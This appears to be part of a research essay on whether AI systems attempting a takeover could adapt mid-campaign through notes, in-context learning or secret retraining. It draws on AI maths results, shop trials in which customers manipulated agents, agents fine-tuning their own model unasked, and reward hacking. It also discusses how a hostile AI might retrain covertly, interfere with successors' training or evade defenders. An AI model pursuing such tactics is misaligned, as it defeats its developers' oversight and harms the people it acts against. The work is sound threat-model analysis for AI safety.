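In October, AI at both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis stated that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method takes roughly

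2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, and this exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is.

Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days. According to Cook (2026), an even simpler one appeared a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. If the AI's proof had depended on as many layers of new concepts as linear algebra has, experts would have needed much longer to learn them before they could simplify anything. They evidently knew the concepts already, but no one had combined them in the right way in the 27 years since the hypothesis was proposed in 1999.

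The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov for an easier version of the problem. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times over that a function is zero at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

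Claude's solution was to chain together many theta lifts. A theta lift is an established technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift in the chain took the place of one unit of multiplicity. For a calculation about the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", because nobody had thought of using theta lifts this way. Byrnes could call it a new combination of familiar ideas, but most mathematicians would probably call it a new idea.

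Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier result. Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, but it made progress on a related problem, the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. His assessment counts against the general agreement that Byrnes cited.

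The Riemann proof was also a very long piece of work. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even at five tokens a line, that is 85 million tokens, more than 40 times the size of the largest context windows in common use. The whole proof could not have fit in Claude's context window, so Claude must have worked on it in pieces and stored the results elsewhere. Much of the length was unnecessary, since a version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the release, but Claude had still completed a connected argument far larger than it could read at one time.

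Three things make this weaker evidence about a frozen attacker. First, Claude had help from a person whose brain could change. Alpöge found the simplified setting that led to the proof and steered Claude towards the right version of the full problem, although he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Second, a number theorist writes in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that they don't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power. Third, Anthropic may have changed the model during those six weeks.

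The model can also use Lean to check whether a proof is right. Byrnes had already objected to an earlier mathematical system because it relied on this kind of checking, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively. That could include much of hacking, where a program either gets in or doesn't, but it does not include finding out whether a general will obey an order during a coup.

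Finally, Claude had learned number theory in training, and the AI that refuted the exponential time hypothesis had learned computer science, so neither result is a version of the linear algebra experiment. Together they show that AI can achieve a great deal with the fields it learned in training, which supports Mallen's point that a model may not need to learn much. They provide little evidence about his view that it could learn a whole new field from its own notes.

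Even the best systems also fail at most of the hard problems people give them. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, and that its AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. That record is impressive in mathematics, where any solved problem is welcome, but an attacker may need to solve the particular problem that the defenders have set. However, few countermeasures are as hard to overcome as a major open problem in mathematics is to solve.

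An attacker also doesn't need to understand why its solution works. Persiflage argues that proving a theorem and understanding the proof are now separate, since Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered all of it. A model could likewise find a way around a defence by trying many possibilities, save the program that worked and run it again later, all without what Byrnes calls real understanding.

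### Notes and skill files

Some people who use AI agents every day think written notes will be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicted in February 2026 that developers would solve continual learning mainly through context and skills, and that this would become clear within the year. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, which the agent loads when it needs them. Mowshowitz saw a practical advantage in notes over training the same lessons into the weights, because notes can move to a new model unchanged. Companies release a better model every few months, and anyone who had trained the old one on their own experience would have to start again or stay one model behind.

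The AI policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind after using two coding agents released that month. When he gave one of them a new project, it looked through his old projects, found a problem he had run into with the same data two months earlier, and planned around it. Ball said he struggled to see why this wasn't learning on the job.

Byrnes can accept this, because he distinguishes keeping track of information from gaining new ways to think. The agent already knew how to program and only needed to be told about a quirk in the data. But much of the useful learning in a campaign would also consist of keeping track of information, such as which accounts the defenders have closed, which official answers emails, and which method failed last week. The agents that attacked print-management software in August 2026 already knew how to write attacks and needed only the details of the new flaws.

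Notes help least with skills that come from practice, such as playing the saxophone, Patel's example. An AI agent can sometimes avoid the problem by saving a working program instead of a description of how to do the task. But it can't save a program for winning an argument with a suspicious official, because each case is different and much of the skill is in the timing.

Notes also become harder to use as they accumulate. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of notes a day will have about 1.5 million after two years, which just fits into the largest context windows. A hundred thousand copies writing at that rate would produce 200 million tokens every day. Software or another copy of the model would then have to select the few notes each copy sees, and a copy can't use a lesson that is left out. Defenders who get hold of the notes can read them, or alter them to mislead the agent.

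### Adapting to opponents in repeated games

Researchers can test this kind of adaptation by having a frozen model play the same opponent many times. The most familiar game for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The model had the full history of the game in its context window before each move.

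Singh and colleagues first had language models play against 240 well-known strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. Then they changed the opponent's strategy mid-game and counted the rounds each player took to recover. The models took 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people. But Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that models adapted more slowly than people, which contradicts their abstract and results.

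Other parts of the comparison don't fit together either. The text credits people with more cooperation after the switch, but the table of results gives them 62.3 percent and the models 66.8 percent. The scores are stranger still. Against an opponent who never switched, the models reportedly cooperated 81.4 percent of the time and averaged 4.25 points. A player can earn at most 3 points in a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so the highest possible average would be

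0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37

At least one of these numbers is wrong unless the scores are on a different scale, and only ten people took part. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models adapt faster than people, but it does show models responding to a change within a few rounds.

Even a reliable result would show only a modest ability. The players chose between two moves that they knew from the start. A strategy called tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, reacts to a betrayal in one round and can be written in a single line of code. Players in this game also see every move, whereas an attacker usually has to work out from mixed results whether the defenders have changed anything. Suppose that half of an attacker's attempts succeed, and then a new countermeasure cuts this to 30 percent. If the attacker knows both figures and starts with even odds that the countermeasure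 is in place, it will need about 36 attempts on average before the odds reach 20 to 1 that something has changed. Good notes keep the results of those attempts together, but the attacker still needs just as many.

Negotiation allows many more moves. Researchers improved a frozen model's results from one negotiation to the next by having it simulate its opponent. One copy of the model uses the record of earlier rounds to imitate the opponent. A second copy generates several approaches, tries each on the imitation and uses the one that does best. A frozen attacker could rehearse against its investigators in a similar way.

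The method is weak against an opponent who deliberately changes tactics, because the imitation is based on the opponent's average behaviour so far. If the opponent uses one tactic for 20 rounds and then switches, the new tactic will make up half of the record only after 20 more rounds. Giving recent rounds more weight speeds this up, but also makes the imitation easier to fool with a short run of misleading moves.

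A mathematical result from 2026 gives more general grounds for thinking that reasoning agents can adapt without retraining. It builds on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. The result covers agents that form beliefs about how the others play, update those beliefs as they watch, and learn to choose a best response to what they believe. Under certain conditions, such agents end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium without any special training for the game.

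One of the conditions matters a great deal here. The agent must have given the opponent's real strategy some probability from the start, even if a very small one. Call this probability w. The probability that the agent's beliefs assign to the whole sequence of the opponent's moves is then at least w times the probability under the real strategy:

P(agent's beliefs) ≥ w × P(real strategy)

Suppose w is one in a million. Each time the agent gives a move half its true probability, the left-hand side halves relative to the right. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the agent can make about 20 such mistakes, on balance, before it has to start predicting well. If w is zero, the inequality puts no limit on the number of mistakes.

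Byrnes makes essentially this objection to in-context learning. He says a learner is limited by the set of possibilities it can consider, and that for a really new field the truth is far outside that set. The guarantee has the same gap as the regret bounds for programs with a fixed list of tactics. It helps an attacker only against opponents whose methods it could have imagined, and even equilibrium play can lose from a weak position.

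### A shop with manipulative customers

Anthropic's shop trials show people adapting to a deployed model outside a laboratory game. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers on Anthropic's chat system. It could search the web, and it could keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window.

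The customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees, soon found they could talk the model into discounts. It handed out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some things away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too. The model sold the cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money.

The model had the information it needed to do better. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again when customers asked. It had understood the lesson at least well enough to state it, and the lesson was short enough to fit in a one-line note. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to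 requests.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave it better tools, including a customer-tracking system and stock records that showed what each item had cost. They also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which Anthropic considered one of the most useful changes. The shop expanded to other cities and largely stopped losing money.

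They also added a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for generous treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. It was built on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thought it probably shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Copies of a frozen model that check one another's work in a campaign could have this problem too.

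Late in 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a version of the shop in their newsroom. One reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade the model that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually made everything free. Another told it that charging money broke a company rule. The model also gave away a games console and ordered a live fish. Andon Labs then installed a newer model with an AI boss, which at first resisted. A reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended the boss's authority, and after some discussion the two AIs accepted them and made everything free again. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

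About 70 journalists could take part in a shared chat, where everyone could see which tricks had worked. The AI shopkeeper could read the same messages, but only the people used them to improve. The result is dated, because companies have released much stronger models in the year since. A model trying to take power might also be less eager to please than one trained to serve customers. But its opponents would have more at stake than the journalists did, and could spend months looking for claims it was too willing to believe.

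All the lasting improvements to the shop came from people. Anthropic trained the new models, and its staff and Andon Labs built the tools and wrote the procedure. The model could have written itself a rule to check prices before quoting them, and a stronger model might have done so. Because the weights and the software changed together, the trials don't show how much the original model would have improved with better tools alone.

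More recent agents have needed less help. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, defenders closed one route on 5 and 6 July, and OpenAI's agents had another within days. But one of the models involved had been trained while the earlier route was still open, so we can't tell from this case how much the agents worked out with frozen weights and how much they had recently learned in training.

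## Could an AI retrain itself in the middle of a campaign?

If notes and tools were not enough to get past a new defence, an AI might try to change its weights. Conficker's author wrote and kept sending out new versions of the worm, and Libratus repaired its poker strategy every night on its builders' processors. But an AI working against its developer would have to arrange for itself a copy of its weights that it could alter, chips to train on, examples of what had failed, a way to tell better behaviour from worse, and a way to send the new weights to its other copies.

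Current agents can sometimes retrain themselves if they have access to all of this. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a September 2026 experiment in which one model with downloadable weights powered both a coding agent and an application. The researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers. Without being told to train anything, it traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and installed the new version, which would also run future instances of the agent. Agents proposed retraining less often when the software offered a clear alternative, and they were less reliable at completing the full update than at proposing it.

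Agents also seem better at running training than at rethinking it. Researchers analysed 1,338 records of agents training other models and found that the agents changed their approach between consecutive training runs only 2.1 percent of the time. A single instruction from a person partway through could improve the result by up to 17 points. This is a serious weakness if a new countermeasure requires a different approach.

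### What an update costs

Low-rank adapters are cheap because they replace a large grid of changes with two thin ones. If W is a grid of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². If d is 8,192 and r is 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or one in 256.

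Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and needs far more memory than running the model. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because the software must track recent changes to each weight as well as the weight itself. A model with 284 billion weights would need about 4.5 terabytes, or at least 33 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Three of those chips could hold the same model for ordinary use, at one byte per weight.

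Sending the result to other sites is easier. A 284-gigabyte set of weights takes about 38 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a 100-megabyte adapter takes less than a second.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and makes the choices that led to success more likely. Cursor frequently updates its Composer model this way, with users' reactions as the feedback. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the company collects billions of tokens from real use. The gains are small. Users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

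An attacker would struggle to measure gains that small. Suppose an update raises an attack's success rate from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80 percent chance of telling the improvement from luck, by the usual 5 percent standard, the attacker needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

attempts with each version. For an improvement from 50 to 52 percent, n is about 9,800. For one from 50 to 80 percent, it is 36. Cursor's customers supply thousands of results in the course of their work, but each attempt against real defenders risks discovery.

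An AI could practise some skills in private, as the agents in the August 2026 print-software campaign did in their test laboratory. Retraining would therefore work best for skills such as hacking, but the AI needs it least there because it can save a working program instead. It would work worst for judging how officials react, because the AI has few examples to learn from.

Even with plenty of feedback, a model can learn the wrong lesson. Cursor's model Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a bad score, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. "Models love to cheat," says Dmytro Dzhulgakov, an engineer who worked on its training, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Defenders could exploit this by setting up fake servers that let the AI in, so that it would train itself to repeat attacks that had gained it nothing.

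### Turning text into weights

Some recent methods skip most of the training. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, present a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that turns a document into an adapter in less than a second. They start from context distillation, which trains a model without the document to imitate its own answers with the document. The adapter should make this difference as small as possible:

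KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

Here c is the document, x is a question and y is an answer. The original model gives the probabilities p, the adapted one gives p′, and KL measures how much they differ. In one test, ordinary distillation took about 40 seconds even when it trained on the exact question it had to answer. In another, it took more than ten minutes with 100 practice questions. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a second network in advance on a very large number of documents. That network then reads a new document once and outputs the adapter.

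On a standard reading test, a model with two billion weights scored 82.5 percent as high with the adapter as it did with the text in its prompt. This result doesn't seem to answer Steven Byrnes's objection that models can't build up new concepts from reading, because the adapter learns to copy what the frozen model would have said after reading the document. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, the adapter has no better answers to copy. Repeating the process might help, because the model would read the second chapter with the first already in its weights, but the tests covered questions about given documents, not learning a subject over many rounds.

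In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a model with 284 billion weights. They first trained their adapter-writing network on five small models, then fitted it to the large one in about three days on 64 H200 chips. That is about 4,600 chip-hours, or roughly $14,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. After that, each new document takes one pass.

In one test, the adapted model had to predict each token of an unseen document from the tokens before it. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens, or about ten pages, it was right 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent without the adapter. If its errors were independent, it would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4 percent of the time, so notes are a better place for passwords and addresses. At 8,192 tokens the adapter hardly helped, and at 16,384 it reduced accuracy to between 22 and 25 percent.

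Devine and colleagues haven't yet trained their system for practical tasks. They cite another system that turned an agent's skill files into adapters and did better than a model with the same files in its context window. But *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which describes a method from October for answering questions about documents, reports that its adapters still do worse than a model with full access to the text.

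| Update | Time | Computing power | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, on a small model | Under 1 second | Less than 12 gigabytes of extra memory | Knowledge of one document |
| Ordinary distillation, on the same model | 40 seconds to over 10 minutes | Up to about 80 gigabytes of extra memory | Knowledge of one document |
| Internalizer, on a large model | One pass, after 3 days of preparation | 64 chips for the preparation | Knowledge of about ten pages |
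| Cursor's reinforcement learning | 5 hours between versions | Not published | Slightly better coding |
| A much more capable model | Usually months | Tens of thousands of chips, by Riemer and Peter's estimate | Broad new abilities |

The fast methods mostly add knowledge, which a frozen model could keep in notes. New skills take longer and need more feedback.

### Continual learning at the end of 2026

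In early 2026, Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported that no leading model could learn by updating its weights during use. Google had already published two designs that do. Titans adds a small memory network whose weights change in response to surprising text, while the main model stays frozen. Hope goes further by updating different layers at different speeds, so that new material does not immediately overwrite the old. The largest published tests used 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

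Hope's slower layers reduced forgetting. In one test, models learned two languages with little written material, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost the first language while learning the second, but a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this was no breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data, and the tests didn't show whether Hope could pick up new skills in real settings.

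Researchers have made more progress since then. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that stays accurate over 1,000 separate changes to a model's knowledge without harming its general reasoning. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can both rewrite its scaffold and update its weights, which earlier research had mostly studied separately.

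In September, though, researchers still listed continual learning among the possible obstacles. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named failure to solve it as one reason superintelligence might not exist in 2036, but he considered that outcome unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said progress might stall where models "can't check themselves well enough". An AI that retrained itself secretly would also have difficulty checking itself, and it would have no developer to correct it.

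Forecasts vary widely. In late 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026, while Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought fixing the shortcomings of AI agents, including this one, would take about a decade. Dwarkesh Patel's median date for AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does was 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028.

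A small survey of AI safety researchers, published in August 2026, found a similar spread. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50 percent chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years. One of them gave 40 percent, but would have given 65 percent for working prototypes. Four of six thought the first transformative AIs, defined as able to do the work of most full-time jobs, would more likely than not be continual learners. Both answers could be right if transformative AI is further off, or if it arrives before continual learners are in wide use. The survey had few respondents and their answers were as much as 70 percentage points apart, so it mainly shows that there is no consensus.

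### Waiting for the next model

An AI might not need to retrain itself if its developer keeps training successors. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 around the same time. Many of these releases were cheaper versions of existing models, but a successor's training data may include accounts of an earlier AI's failed attack. The economist Samuel Hammond argued in February that true continual learning might add little when smarter models arrive every few months.

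Hammond was writing about ordinary use, but in a takeover, a better successor helps the first AI only if it shares the first AI's aims or can be used without noticing. One way to arrange this is to interfere with the successor's training, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because it gives an AI a reason to shape later ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that the models that have tried to influence other models' training data were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication.

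A successor could also go wrong in the same way because the developer used the same training methods. But if each AI wanted power for itself, the two would be rivals despite having the same kind of goal. An AI could leave notes asking its successor for help, but the successor might show them to the developer.

The developer also decides when to train and on what. If it discovered the takeover attempt, it could change its methods or stop releasing models, so this route is most useful to an AI that nobody suspects.

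### Would the retrained AI want the same things?

Retraining could change an AI's goals as well as its skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", so learning a new skill can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Irregular saw this happen when its agents' fine-tuning removed a refusal the model had learned. A hostile AI's goals would be in the same weights, with no better protection from retraining.

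The rewards themselves could cause the change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to the way people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. An AI that trained on successful break-ins might similarly come to favour breaking in, even when waiting would serve its original plan better. It might also reason its way to new goals after noticing that its old ones conflict. In the August survey, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative AIs significantly.

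Small risks add up if updates are frequent. Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of permanently changing the AI's goals. After two years of weekly updates, the chance that its goals are still intact is 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35 percent. With daily updates, it is less than 0.1 percent. The AI could keep an old copy to test each new version, but the copy would then have to judge from behaviour whether a changed model can be trusted, just as the AI's developer does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable puts off further training for this reason.

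Copies that learn separately could also diverge. One might learn that an official is helpful and another that he is an informant, and after enough updates they might disagree about the plan itself. The AI could avoid this by training in one place and sending every copy the same weights, but then one bad update would affect them all. Combining what separate copies have learned is harder. *Latent Merger* (2026) shows that in November researchers were still working out how to merge adapters made from different documents.

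### Who gains more from the time?

In the imaginary campaign described earlier, defenders closed off a fifth of the attacker's remaining tactics every six weeks. If the attacker stops for w weeks to retrain, it keeps a share of its tactics equal to

0.8^(w/6)

An attacker that pauses for three days to update itself keeps 98 percent of its tactics, so if it started with 100, it comes out ahead if the update gives it two new ones. After a six-month pause it keeps 38 percent and needs more than 62 new tactics to make up the loss. Short updates are therefore easy to justify if they work, while a pause long enough to train a much better model mostly helps the defenders.

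However, the AI could train one copy while the others continued the campaign, losing only the use of some chips. Any copies the defenders were practising on would then go out of date. If the AI did pause the campaign, defenders could use the time for slow work such as installing patches.

Whether anyone would notice the training depends on its size and where it runs. Sixty-four H200 chips use up to about 45 kilowatts, which would hardly show on a large data centre's electricity bill. Twenty thousand would use 14 megawatts. Inside an AI company, even a large job might look normal, and outsiders would struggle to check. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) cites researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, who found that policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated AI research. They also found that policymakers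 depend too much on what the companies choose to disclose.

If defenders found a secret training run, they could stop it by cutting off its access to chips, even if they didn't know what the AI was trying to learn. But an adapter that takes seconds to make would probably be finished before they could act.
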